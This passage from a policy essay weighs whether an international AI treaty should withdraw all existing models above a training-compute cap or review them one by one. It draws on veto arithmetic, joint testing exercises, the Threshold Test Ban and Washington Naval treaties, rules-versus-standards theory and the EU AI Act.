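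*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the same forum, criticizes a scenario by the AI Futures Project for leaving the decision to diplomacy. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning while in use. Chinese regulators consider it safe and American regulators want to ban it, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until China gives in. The essay objects that international agreements exist to limit this kind of bargaining. It adds that any procedure acceptable to one country would tend to be unacceptable to the other, and that neither is likely to let third countries break a tie.

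One of the scenario's authors replied that openness about research would still be much better than the present situation, even if the nations muddled through case by case. That is a reasonable defense of a general framework, but it works less well for a clause that requires decisions on a hundred models, because presidents can't call each other about each one.

The essay also compares AI evaluations to missile warning systems. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar stations can detect a missile launch, and each side knows the other has this ability. The essay argues that deterrence would be weaker if the warning came from a panel of experts known for disagreeing. Evaluators of today's strongest models are in roughly the same position as that panel.

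### What a veto does to the list of models

The following table shows what happens to an American model when both states must agree on any change to the default outcome.

| American vote | Chinese vote | Stays unless both agree to withdraw it | Goes unless both agree to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | Stays | Stays |
| Keep | Withdraw | Stays | Withdrawn |
| Withdraw | Keep | Stays | Withdrawn |
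| Withdraw | Withdraw | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |

If each state always votes for its own models and against its rival's, the United States will vote to keep every American model and China will vote to withdraw it. If models stay in use by default, each state can block the withdrawal of its own models, so none are withdrawn. If models are withdrawn by default, each state can block the approval of its rival's models, so every model is withdrawn, as in a blanket withdrawal, but with the added cost of the reviews.

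States would probably not be quite this cynical. Assume that the list contains 100 models from the two countries, that an accurate test would fail 20 of them, and that each state votes on the evidence three times out of four and otherwise follows its interest. Under a default of continued use, a dangerous model is withdrawn only if its home state agrees, so 15 of the 20 would go. Under a default of withdrawal, all 20 would go, because the rival would vote against them whether it followed the evidence or its interest. But a safe model would stay only if the rival agreed, so 20 of the 80 safe models would go too. The home state therefore has the deciding vote under continued use, and the rival has it under withdrawal.

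Governments can also trade votes. Suppose each gains 10 points from keeping its own models and loses 6 when its rival does the same. If both keep all their models, each ends up with 4 points, and if both withdraw them all, each gets nothing. If the default is withdrawal, the two governments would therefore be tempted to clear each other's models, including those that had failed their tests. If the loss were 12 points instead of 6, both would prefer to withdraw everything and could agree to do so under either default. Easy bargaining therefore makes both the default and the test results less important.

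The default matters more when the two sides have different amounts to lose. Suppose the United States gains 15 points from its own models and loses 4 from China's, while China gains 6 from its own and loses 8 from America's. Keeping every model is then worth 11 points to the United States and −2 to China. China has to accept that loss if models stay by default, but if they are withdrawn by default, it can ask for something in return for its votes, such as access to American chips. The United States would therefore want models to stay by default and China would want them withdrawn, whatever either thought about safety.

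Open weights would make the American position worse, because a Chinese veto would remove more than an American one. The developer of a closed American model could switch it off everywhere if China blocked it, but copies of an open-weight Chinese model would remain on private machines after an American veto. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Axios that there was "a huge overlap" between the best open-source models and the best Chinese ones.

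A treaty could limit the damage from vetoes by giving each state five objections to use across the whole list, so that at most ten models would be withdrawn for political reasons. The states would probably use their objections on the most valuable models, though. Alternatively, the treaty could require an objecting state to name a test the model failed and present its evidence to a panel. Each state would appoint half the panel, and the two states would draw the chair by lot from a list both had approved in advance. Neither would have to give a third state a permanent tiebreaking vote, but both would have to accept that they might lose an important model because of which chair was drawn.

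### How far joint testing has come

Governments have some experience of testing AI models together, mostly among allies. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025.

In the pilot exercise, the members used one software package from Singapore and one from the UK to test Llama 3.1-405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. According to a summary by Korea AISI, the South Korean government's institute, the exercise showed that multilingual testing was possible but that the members needed to align their methods. None of the tests measured a dangerous ability. Rivals will need to align their methods before they compare scores in hacking if even friendly institutes need to do so for mathematics.

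In the next exercise, in February 2025, Singapore, Japan and the UK led safety and cybersecurity tests of two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) wanted to learn whether results changed with the language and how well AI graders matched human ones. Korea AISI lists the main difficulties as subjective grading, imperfect translation and the limits of automatic scoring. A review shared by Chinese and American officials would face all three, and a grader's judgment about an ambiguous answer could determine whether a product worth billions of dollars stays on the market.

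The July 2025 exercise dealt with agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) led the work on cybersecurity. The European Union's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The organizers concentrated on how to conduct such tests and did not try to rank the models. UK AISI lists the participants as Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. China and the United States, which would share control of the MIRI draft's council, were therefore both absent from the most relevant exercise. China was not a founding member of the network, while the United States had helped to lead the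 pilot.

American and Chinese officials have talked about AI separately. *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (eNCA, 2026) reports that economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns in New York in September. A few days later, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews. The difference is less serious than it looks, since "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. But a treaty that used the American term would have to define it. After the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump said that he and President Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance.

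Before that summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped the two countries would exchange testing norms. Such an exchange would be useful, but a state can learn how its rival tests models and still reject the results. Trump had also been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

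The incident channel is also vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The governments had not even publicly decided when an incident is serious enough to report, which is a smaller version of choosing a pass mark.

The summit did produce agreement on one danger. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This rule covers how armed forces use AI and could apply to any model, so it doesn't help a reviewer decide which ones to withdraw.

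The White House framework of August 2026 lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release, under agreed security terms. Axios reports that the White House does not plan to publish the framework, which explicitly avoids restricting open models after their release. It therefore doesn't cover Chinese open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. One source told Axios that companies cooperate to stay on good terms with the government, and that China "doesn't care about that".

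The framework could give American officials practice in testing, but it would contribute little to an international review. It applies to models before release, while the clause concerns models already in use. Its terms are also secret, so a Chinese official couldn't tell which tests an American model had been given or whether the pass mark was reasonable.

In 2025, the US administration also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department considered expanding its Entity List, which effectively cuts foreign firms off from American business without a license. Such measures could keep a rival's models out of a country's market without a treaty. But if a government banned those models during negotiations over a common review, the other side would find it harder to believe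 that the tests were about safety.

IFP recommends using the bilateral dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing the risks of rapid gains in AI ability, and to prepare ways of verifying them. It also suggests that countries with national AI institutes develop technical capacity together. It proposes that Congress give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. These are sensible first steps for states that want case-by-case review, but much remains to be done.

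### Whether a number avoids the argument

States can adopt a blanket rule without agreeing on dangers, tests or scores. Scher and colleagues argue that treaties often use numerical caps because a number prevents disputes about what vaguer language means. They cite, for example, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT). The treaty's history supports their argument but also shows that states can dispute a numerical limit for years.

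The drafting was quick. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a Russian recollection of the talks, puts it at about three weeks. The two governments then spent much longer disputing how to measure an explosion in the other's territory. Seismologists estimate its size from the strength of the waves it sends through the ground, using a formula of the form

magnitude = a + b × log10(yield),

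where yield is the size in kilotons and a and b depend on the test site. Wet, dense rock gives a different signal from dry, porous rock. If b is 0.8, an analyst whose value for a is too low by 0.3 will overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.8), or about 2.4. A lawful test of 150 kilotons would then look like one of about 360.

The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) argued that the accusations were wrong because analysts had not properly allowed for geological differences between the American and Soviet test sites. Statistical studies of the Soviet tests also found yields consistent with the limit. Both governments accepted the 150-kiloton limit, but they could not agree on whether a particular explosion had exceeded it.

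They resolved the dispute by measuring explosions together. In the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured one nuclear test in Nevada and another at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the experiments let each side's experts assess how the other measured yields. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on June 1, 1990, for the 1974 treaty and a related 1976 treaty, neither of which had been ratified. The committee then wrote a classified report of more than 100 pages on matters including Soviet compliance and possible ways to cheat.

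The treaty took effect on December 11, 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed. The Arms Control Association lists on-site inspections, seismic monitoring and hydrodynamic measurements among the verification methods. Hydrodynamic measurements track the shock wave in the rock close to the explosion, so they depend less on the geology between the test site and a distant seismic station. Measurement was one cause of the delay, and disagreement about the treaty within the US government was another.

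During those years, both governments said they were observing the limit, and the evidence suggests that the Soviet Union largely was. An agreed limit can therefore restrain states before they have settled how to measure it. The two sides had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them, according to the reference article *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*.

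Compute is similarly hard to measure. For DeepSeek-V3, a plausible but wrong guess about the chips' efficiency gave an estimate three times the true figure, a slightly larger error than in the seismic example. A rule for models close to the cap could follow the nuclear understanding and treat a small apparent excess as a reason to consult rather than accuse.

States would also bargain over the cap itself. In mid-2025, all known models above 10^26 FLOP came from American companies, so China would have had no known models to withdraw under a cap at that level. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would cover models from both countries. Each government can work out what it would lose at any cap, just as it can with any pass mark. A blanket rule has the advantage that governments would have this argument only once, whereas under review they could have it again for each danger, test and important model.

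Evaluations would be harder to calibrate than seismic measurements, because a nuclear explosion has a true yield that scientists can check by several methods. Two teams that test a model under different conditions can get different results and both be right. Joint experiments could narrow this disagreement, but they couldn't establish a single correct value.

The two governments could still start such experiments without giving up any secrets. China's DeepSeek-R1 and the American gpt-oss-120B are both open-weight and above a 10^24 cap. American and Chinese teams could test both models on the same published tasks, exchange their full logs and find out why their results differed. Each side could also let the other's auditors estimate the compute used in a modest training run from its records, then reveal the measured total. The governments would learn how accurate the auditors were when the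 developer cooperated, but they would learn less about auditing a run that ended years earlier and left incomplete records.

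## Predictability and mistakes under each rule

States can agree on a compute cap more easily than on a test result, and a cap lets people work out in advance which models will be withdrawn. But a cap also leads to mistakes that a careful reviewer would avoid. Legal theorists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly in ordinary laws.

### The theory of rules and standards

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, treated the precision of a law as an economic choice. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, developed the idea by asking when officials decide what a law requires. They decide before people act if the law is a rule, and afterwards, case by case, if it is a standard. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unsafe speed is a standard.

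A rule costs more to write, because lawmakers have to study roads and cars before they can choose a good limit. It costs less to apply, because a driver only needs a speedometer and a court only needs a radar reading. The extra work of writing it therefore pays off when

number of cases > extra cost of writing the rule ÷ saving per case.

A speed limit applies to millions of similar journeys, so it easily passes this test. An agreement on AI models would apply to dozens of models, or perhaps a little over a hundred, which differ widely. Suppose specialists needed 600 person-weeks to write a precise rule separating dangerous models from safe ones, and the rule saved ten person-weeks of judgment on each model. It would be worth writing if it applied to more than 60 models. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, there are probably enough models to justify the work, but with a cap of 10^26 there are not.

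Blanket withdrawal avoids this burden because the treaty already sets a compute cap for new training, and the drafters only have to apply it to existing models too. But they chose that cap to stop future models from becoming dangerous, and nobody has studied whether it separates the dangerous existing models from the safe ones.

Kaplow also separates the timing of a decision from its complexity, so a rule can be detailed and a standard can be simple. The states could publish a long list of tests and pass marks before anyone examines a model, which would give review some of the predictability of a rule. That list would be the expensive kind of rule in the example above.

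Kaplow also argues that rules improve compliance, because people are more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out what it requires. This benefit is smaller for existing models, because no developer can go back and train one with less compute. A clear rule can still affect what developers train before the agreement takes effect and how customers prepare.

### Who can plan ahead

A blanket rule gives developers the most certainty. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) advised a Californian working group on which AI models a law should cover. They consider compute thresholds clearer than more subjective tests, because compute varies so much between models that a developer usually knows whether its model is above the threshold. xAI, for example, would know without legal advice that Grok-3 is above 10^24 FLOP.

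Customers know less than developers about which models exceed the cap. A hospital that uses Llama 3.1-405B can look up the model's training compute, but one that uses a Claude model usually can't, and even specialists misjudged the 2026 Claude models until Kaplan's disclosure. Customers can start to predict what will happen to their model when the authority publishes its list. After that, a blanket rule gives them a definite date by which they must switch to another model.

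Under review, customers have to guess whether their model will be withdrawn. Suppose a business can switch models for $1 million if it plans ahead, or $3 million in a hurry. It should start preparing if it thinks the chance of withdrawal is above one third. If the model then passes, the business has wasted the $1 million. If a rushed switch would cost $6 million instead, the threshold falls to one sixth. Some customers will therefore leave models that reviewers later clear, which will reduce the benefit of clearing them.

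Governments can predict their rivals' losses more easily under a blanket rule. If China knows that an American model must go offline on March 1, it can check on March 2 whether the public service has closed, although internal use is harder to see. Under case-by-case review, China might see the same model still running six months later and be unable to tell whether the reviewers were slow, the model had passed or the United States was obstructing the process. Publishing the order and dates of the reviews would remove some of the suspicion this causes.

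### The rush before the deadline

Developers would probably have a year or more of warning before an agreement took effect. They could finish new models above the cap in that time, and whether they did would depend partly on what they expected to happen to those models.

Suppose a developer can launch a large model six months before the agreement takes effect. The model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $100 million a month after running costs. If withdrawal is certain, the developer earns $600 million and loses $400 million overall, so it won't build the model. If it expects a 50% chance of passing a review that would allow another 12 months of sales, its expected income rises to $1.2 billion and the project makes $200 million. Any chance of passing above one third makes the project worthwhile.

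The cap could make this reward larger. No one could lawfully train a new model above it, so a model that passed would have no larger successors to compete with and might sell for three years instead of one. A developer would then need only an 11% chance of clearance to break even. Even a strict agency might clear a larger share than that, so its reviews could still encourage developers to hurry.

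The incentive is greatest when the agreement leaves all existing models in use, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft does. The institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* roughly expects the agreement to take effect one to two years after the paper was written, which would give developers time to finish more models. In the example above, a developer that was sure of keeping its model would make $800 million.

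A developer can still benefit from training a model it knows will be withdrawn. If it could launch the model 12 months before the deadline, it would earn $1.2 billion in that time and make a profit. It could also use the model internally to develop smaller ones. A blanket rule therefore mainly discourages models that would launch too late to earn back their cost.

Developers can also influence a review by making withdrawal more expensive. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) analyzes this problem through the example of a regulator that wants banks to hold more capital. If the regulator sets the requirement only after seeing what the banks do, a single large bank can deliberately hold little capital. The regulator may then decide that a strict requirement is no longer worth imposing, because raising the bank's capital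 would be costly. The bank expects this, so the threat of a strict standard isn't credible.

An AI developer could do much the same by signing up as many hospitals, banks and government offices as possible before the review. Suppose a model's expected harm is 6 points, and withdrawing it would do society 2 points of harm at launch but 10 after a year of adoption. A reviewer who weighed these harms honestly would withdraw the model at launch but keep it a year later, although it was equally dangerous both times.

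Kotowski and colleagues find that a rule set in advance avoids this problem, but they assume that the regulator always enforces a rule it has announced, and governments might not. If developers thought that having enough dependent customers would persuade governments to drop a blanket withdrawal, they would have the same reason to rush.

The model also includes an argument for standards, which is that a regulator can learn from what firms do before it decides. This helps more when the regulator is very uncertain about the right policy, as it would be with AI. But firms' behavior is a less reliable guide when a few large firms know the regulator is watching, and a few large firms make most of the strongest AI models.

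### How firm the number is

Until states agree on a cap, a developer can't tell whether a blanket rule would withdraw all its main models or none. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, and only four specify a threshold above which they would prohibit training. Scher and colleagues set it at 10^24 FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10^25, and the other two proposals at 10^27. A blanket withdrawal in mid-2025 would have removed 50 to 100 models at the lowest threshold and no publicly known model at the highest.

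Even an agreed cap will not stay put, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. To hold ability constant, the states would have to lower the cap at the same pace:

cap after t years = original cap ÷ (yearly factor)^t.

At the slowest of these rates, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would fall to 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. At the fastest, it would fall below 2 × 10^23 within a year. If the lowered cap also applied to existing models, three models that were lawful at the start would soon have to be withdrawn.

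| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time until withdrawal, 3 times a year | Time until withdrawal, 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 8 months | 2 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 10 months | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 13 months | 4 months |

Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery would justify lowering a cap of 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^24 in a single step, which would catch all three models. Their draft bans algorithm research to slow this kind of progress, and an agreement without such a ban would have to revise its cap more often.

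Under the yearly review in the 2023 draft, customers would at least know when a change might come. The emergency changes in MIRI's draft would come without warning and lapse after thirty days unless the council approved them. If such a change applied to existing models, a company could lose its model on June 1 and get it back on July 1.

The main reason to lower the cap is that better algorithms make a new 10^24 FLOP training run more dangerous. They don't change a model trained in 2025, so the treaty could lower the cap for new training as often as necessary and keep the original cap for deciding which old models to withdraw.

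Old models can improve without much new training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a model can become more capable by reasoning longer, producing many answers and keeping the best, or looking up information as it works. None of this adds to its training compute. Fine-tuning adds some, but typically less than 1% of the amount used in pretraining. Lowering the cap would be a poor response to these gains, because it would withdraw old models based on their size rather than how much they had improved.

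For the revisions that remain, Arnold and Bernardo suggest regular reviews with consistent timelines, adequate notice and a purpose clause that limits what a revision may do. These protections matter more when lowering a threshold takes away a product than in the ordinary regulation they were writing about, where it adds paperwork. A treaty might, for example, allow the cap to fall by no more than a factor of three in a year and delay the effect of any change on existing models for six months. These limits would slow the states' response to a real emergency, so the states would need a separate power to suspend a particular model on evidence of danger, which is a form of case-by-case review.

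### Models close to the line

Most developers know whether their models are above a cap, but those close to it may not. Counts from mid-2025 allow an estimate of how many models would be in doubt under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. There were 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP and 33 above 10^25, so 17 to 67 were between the two. If these are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 30% of them are within a factor of two of the cap. That makes 5 to 20 models above the cap whose developers might plausibly dispute the result, plus an unknown number just below it. For all other models, a blanket rule is as predictable as its supporters say.

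The doubt is partly about which compute to count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes disagreement over whether a threshold should count only pretraining or also post-training and the compute used to run the model. If running the model counted, heavy use alone could push a model over the cap. Take a model with 10 billion parameters that took 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Each token it reads or writes takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP more. At 100 billion tokens a day, it would reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP after 250 days, and the authority would have to withdraw it. A clause on existing models should therefore count only training.

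### Making review more predictable

If the agency publishes its review criteria, a developer can run similar tests itself and estimate its chances of passing. How much this helps depends on details that negotiators could easily overlook.

Suppose reviewers give a model 29 attempts at a forbidden task, and the states consider a true success rate of 2% tolerable and 20% dangerous. If the agency withdraws a model after a single success, a model with a 2% rate has a 44% chance of failing, so its developer can't reliably predict the result. If the agency withdraws a model only after three or more successes, the same model has a 2% chance of failing, and a model with a 20% rate still fails 95% of the time. The second pass mark is a little less safe but far more predictable. For a task so dangerous that even a 2% rate is unacceptable, the agency would have to keep the stricter pass mark and accept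 the uncertainty.

Precedent also makes case-by-case review more predictable. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) discusses how interpretation and precedent change legal commands over time. Once an official has decided a case under a standard and others follow the decision, the standard works more like a rule for similar cases. If the agency withdrew a model because it could break into a hardened network, the developer of a stronger hacking model could expect the same decision. For this to work, the agency would have to publish its reasons and follow them in later cases, even when a government disliked the result.

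But reviews of a few dozen models can't set much precedent, especially if the models differ widely. Developers can't infer much from a decision about a chatbot if their own model is trained on biological data. The first developers reviewed would also have the least guidance, and they might well be the makers of the strongest models, which the agency has good reason to review first. The agency also can't publish its most sensitive test questions, so developers would have to prepare for them from a general description.

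Arnold and Bernardo mention exemptions based on a model's record, such as having been in use for months without materially contributing to a particular risk. Developers and customers could tell more easily whether a model meets this criterion than whether it would pass a secret test. The criterion would be reasonable for fraud or harassment, where harm soon becomes visible. It would be much weaker for biological attacks, since a single one would be a disaster and many months without one would prove very little.

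### Counting the mistakes

A rule's predictability has little value if its results are usually wrong. Suppose 80 models are above the cap and 8 of them are dangerous. Blanket withdrawal removes all 80, so it needlessly withdraws 72 models but leaves no dangerous one in use.

Now assume that a review catches 80% of the dangerous models and clears 90% of the safe ones. On average it will make 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 false clearances and 72 × 0.1 = 7.2 needless withdrawals. The blanket rule avoids the 1.6 false clearances at the price of 64.8 additional needless withdrawals. It is therefore better only if

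cost of a false clearance ÷ cost of a needless withdrawal > 64.8 ÷ 1.6 = 40.5.

If developers understate their models' abilities and the review catches only half of the dangerous models, it wrongly clears four and the figure falls to 16.2.

All of these inputs are assumed, because nobody knows how many existing models are dangerous or how accurate a treaty review would be. The table shows how much the answer depends on the inputs.

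| Assumptions for 80 models | False clearances | Needless withdrawals under review | Blanket rule better if the cost ratio exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 dangerous, review catches 80% and clears 90% of safe models | 1.6 | 7.2 | 40.5 |
| Same, but understating cuts detection to 50% | 4 | 7.2 | 16.2 |
| Only 2 dangerous | 0.4 | 7.8 | 175.5 |
| 20 dangerous | 4 | 6 | 13.5 |
| 8 dangerous, stricter review catches 95% and clears 60% of safe models | 0.4 | 28.8 | 108 |

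The number of dangerous models matters as much as the quality of the review. In *Considerations*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the sense that concerned it, but might be close to some dangerous abilities. If no model above the cap is dangerous, blanket withdrawal has only drawbacks. But the institute wrote *Considerations* before GPT-6 Astra, and the UK's network tests suggest that the number of models dangerous for cyberattacks is no longer zero, at least when the safeguards are off.

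A drafter who worries about false clearances could adopt the stricter review in the last row instead of the blanket rule. It makes 1.2 fewer false clearances than the ordinary review but 21.6 more needless withdrawals, so it is the better review when the cost ratio is above 18. Above 108, withdrawing every model is better than either review. These thresholds depend on evaluators catching 95% of dangerous models, which today's tests have not shown they can do.

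Suppose a needless withdrawal costs society $1 billion on average, and each dangerous model that stays in use has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $5 trillion. A false clearance then has an expected cost of $50 billion. Mistakes would cost a total of $72 billion under the blanket rule, $87 billion under the ordinary review and $49 billion under the stricter one. If the chance of disaster is 5%, the expected cost of a false clearance rises to $250 billion, and the blanket rule is easily the cheapest of the three.

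These averages don't show the large risk that at least one dangerous model stays in use. If each one independently has an 80% chance of being caught, the review has a 17% chance (0.8^8) of catching all eight and an 83% chance of missing at least one. The mistakes may not be independent, though, because a single flaw in a biology test could let several models through at once. That would make both a perfect result and a very bad one more likely.

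The calculation also leaves out time. Blanket withdrawal can take effect as soon as the agreement does, while reviewing every model may take more than a year. If models stay in use until they are reviewed, even the dangerous ones the agency catches will have run for months. If they are withdrawn until then, users temporarily lose the safe models too.

Neither rule removes dangerous models below the cap. If there were eight of those as well, the blanket rule would remove half of all dangerous models and the ordinary review 40%. The difference in the number of models removed would be the same, but both rules would remove a smaller share of the dangerous models than the table suggests. The blanket rule might also make this problem a little worse, because customers who lost a large model would look for the best one below the cap, which no reviewer would have tested.

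### Harm that no one can undo

The best argument for blanket withdrawal is that the worst mistakes under review are permanent. If someone uses a cleared model to start a pandemic, withdrawing it afterwards won't undo the deaths. A safe model that the states have withdrawn can return to use, as long as they sealed its weights instead of deleting them. MIRI makes a similar argument for a low cap on new training, which it compares to braking hard when driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

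MIRI does not apply this reasoning to existing models, which its draft leaves in use. But Scher and colleagues write that if a model capable of catastrophic harm already exists, governments must control how people use it as well as what they train. They say the same of models that can do a substantial part of AI research. Their permission for existing models therefore depends on those models being safe enough to run. A reader who thinks the models of late 2026 no longer meet that condition could accept the rest of their argument and still support withdrawal.

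Existing models can also be dangerous in combination, even if no single one is. AI companies use their current models to build the next ones, and a secret project could do the same. A reviewer who checked each model only for the harm it could cause by itself might approve all of them and miss how much they would speed up that project. Withdrawing every model above the cap would deny the project this help, except from open-weight copies that can't be withdrawn.

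However, the argument from irreversible harm can also justify withdrawing models below the cap, because if the possible loss is human extinction, almost any probability of it outweighs the value of a chatbot. Supporters of a blanket rule therefore need some evidence that models above the cap are considerably more dangerous than those just below it.

The case for review is strongest on predictability and mistakes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". A distilled model can come close to the ability of a larger one with far less compute, and a large model trained with old methods may be weaker than a small new one. Arnold and Bernardo defend compute as a first filter because the models with the most compute are, in general, the most capable and the most widely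 used, but they recommend following it with capability evaluations. Since the filter is right only on average, it is a good way to choose which models to test but a much weaker reason to withdraw one without testing it.

The other argument for review is that a blanket rule loses the benefits of safe models. In the main example, nine out of ten models it withdraws are safe. Sealing the weights limits this loss because the models can be restored later, but that would be too late for a patient whose illness a withdrawn model would have caught, and a small company may not survive the wait. The losses would also be certain and visible, unlike the disasters avoided, so governments would face constant pressure to relax the rule. If they did, they would lose the predictability that was a main reason for choosing it.

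The disagreement therefore depends largely on how bad a false clearance could be. Someone who mainly fears serious but recoverable harm, such as a wave of cyberattacks, will find it hard to justify treating a false clearance as 40 or 100 times worse than a needless withdrawal for most models. Someone who thinks a cleared model could help cause an irreversible catastrophe will find both numbers far too low. More testing could show how many models are dangerous and how often reviewers miss them, but it can't show how much weight to give a disaster that has never happened.

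## Rules that combine withdrawal with exemptions

States can treat some above-cap models differently from others. They could withdraw models by default but let developers contest the decision, exempt certain models by name, keep old models in use while banning large improvements to them, or start with a simple rule and replace it once better assessments exist. Each design has a precedent or a published draft, and each can fail in a different way.

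### A presumption that developers can rebut

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be as capable as the most advanced models, and therefore to pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer can dispute this by sending arguments with its notification to show that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the classification stands.

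Disputing the classification doesn't postpone the extra duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they end when the developer learns that the Commission has accepted its arguments. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give reasons that have arisen since the decision. Exceptions in both directions make sense because training compute is, in the words of the Commission's guidelines, an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities.

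A developer that loses the argument must evaluate its model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but it can keep selling it. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also had a separate power to withdraw models. It prefers to begin with technical discussions and to use its formal powers if those are not enough. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that it could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Public reports don't make clear how many developers have contested the presumption,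 or whether any has succeeded.

A drafter could copy this procedure and make withdrawal the consequence, but nearly all developers would then contest it. Most of the relevant companies have little to gain from a dispute now, because they have signed the EU's code of practice and already do much of what the extra duties require. With 120 models above a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the agency would soon have to review almost as many models as it would under a case-by-case system.

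Article 52 also sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. That matters little while the model stays on sale, but if a model had to go offline until the agency replied, a slow answer would do as much damage as a refusal.

The grounds for an exception would have to change too. In the EU, a developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Llama 3.1-405B is above the threshold, but it dates from 2024 and is far behind the best models of late 2026, so Meta would have a reasonable case. If a treaty withdrew those better models, Llama might become one of the most advanced still in use, and the same argument would fail. A treaty should therefore test each model on a fixed list of dangerous tasks rather than compare it with other models.

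Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, argues that the EU's threshold could swamp the Commission with models above it and still miss dangerous ones below it, such as distilled models. Specialized models for biology or for finding software flaws could also escape, because the systemic-risk rules cover only general-purpose models. The Commission's power to designate a model deals with some of these gaps, but it doesn't extend to those specialized models.

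A compute rule can be unclear about which training compute counts. In its briefing, Slaughter and May reads the guidelines as excluding the compute used to train a larger model when a developer distills a smaller one from it. PPC Land had reported that the guidelines include that compute. A treaty drafter shouldn't rely on the EU's method to settle the question, because the answer determines whether a cap covers most distilled models.

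### Exemptions by name

States could avoid many of these disputes by listing the exempt models in the treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed the warships that were exempt, and its history shows how one exemption can lead to others.

When the conference opened on November 12, 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the naval powers scrap the battleships and battlecruisers they were building and start no new ones for ten years. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, he would have let the United States, Britain and Japan each keep one recently completed ship. Japan wanted both *Nagato* and the newer *Mutsu*. Strong feeling in Japan led its delegate, Admiral Katō, to make an "earnest plea", according to a December 14 press report in the newspaper archive Papers Past. Japanese schoolchildren had donated money for *Mutsu*.

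The three countries had agreed on a 5:5:3 ratio of naval strength, and Hughes told Katō that if Japan kept *Mutsu*, the United States and Britain would have to build as well. The Americans could finish two ships already under construction, but Britain had nothing comparable. Its delegate, Arthur Balfour, argued that its newest ship, *Hood*, had been designed before the lessons of the Battle of Jutland, and asked to build two very large ships of a new design. Hughes agreed to two new ships but limited them to 35,000 tons each. They settled the matter in three days of private meetings.

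| Country | Ships beyond Hughes's first proposal | Ships given up in return |
|---|---|---|
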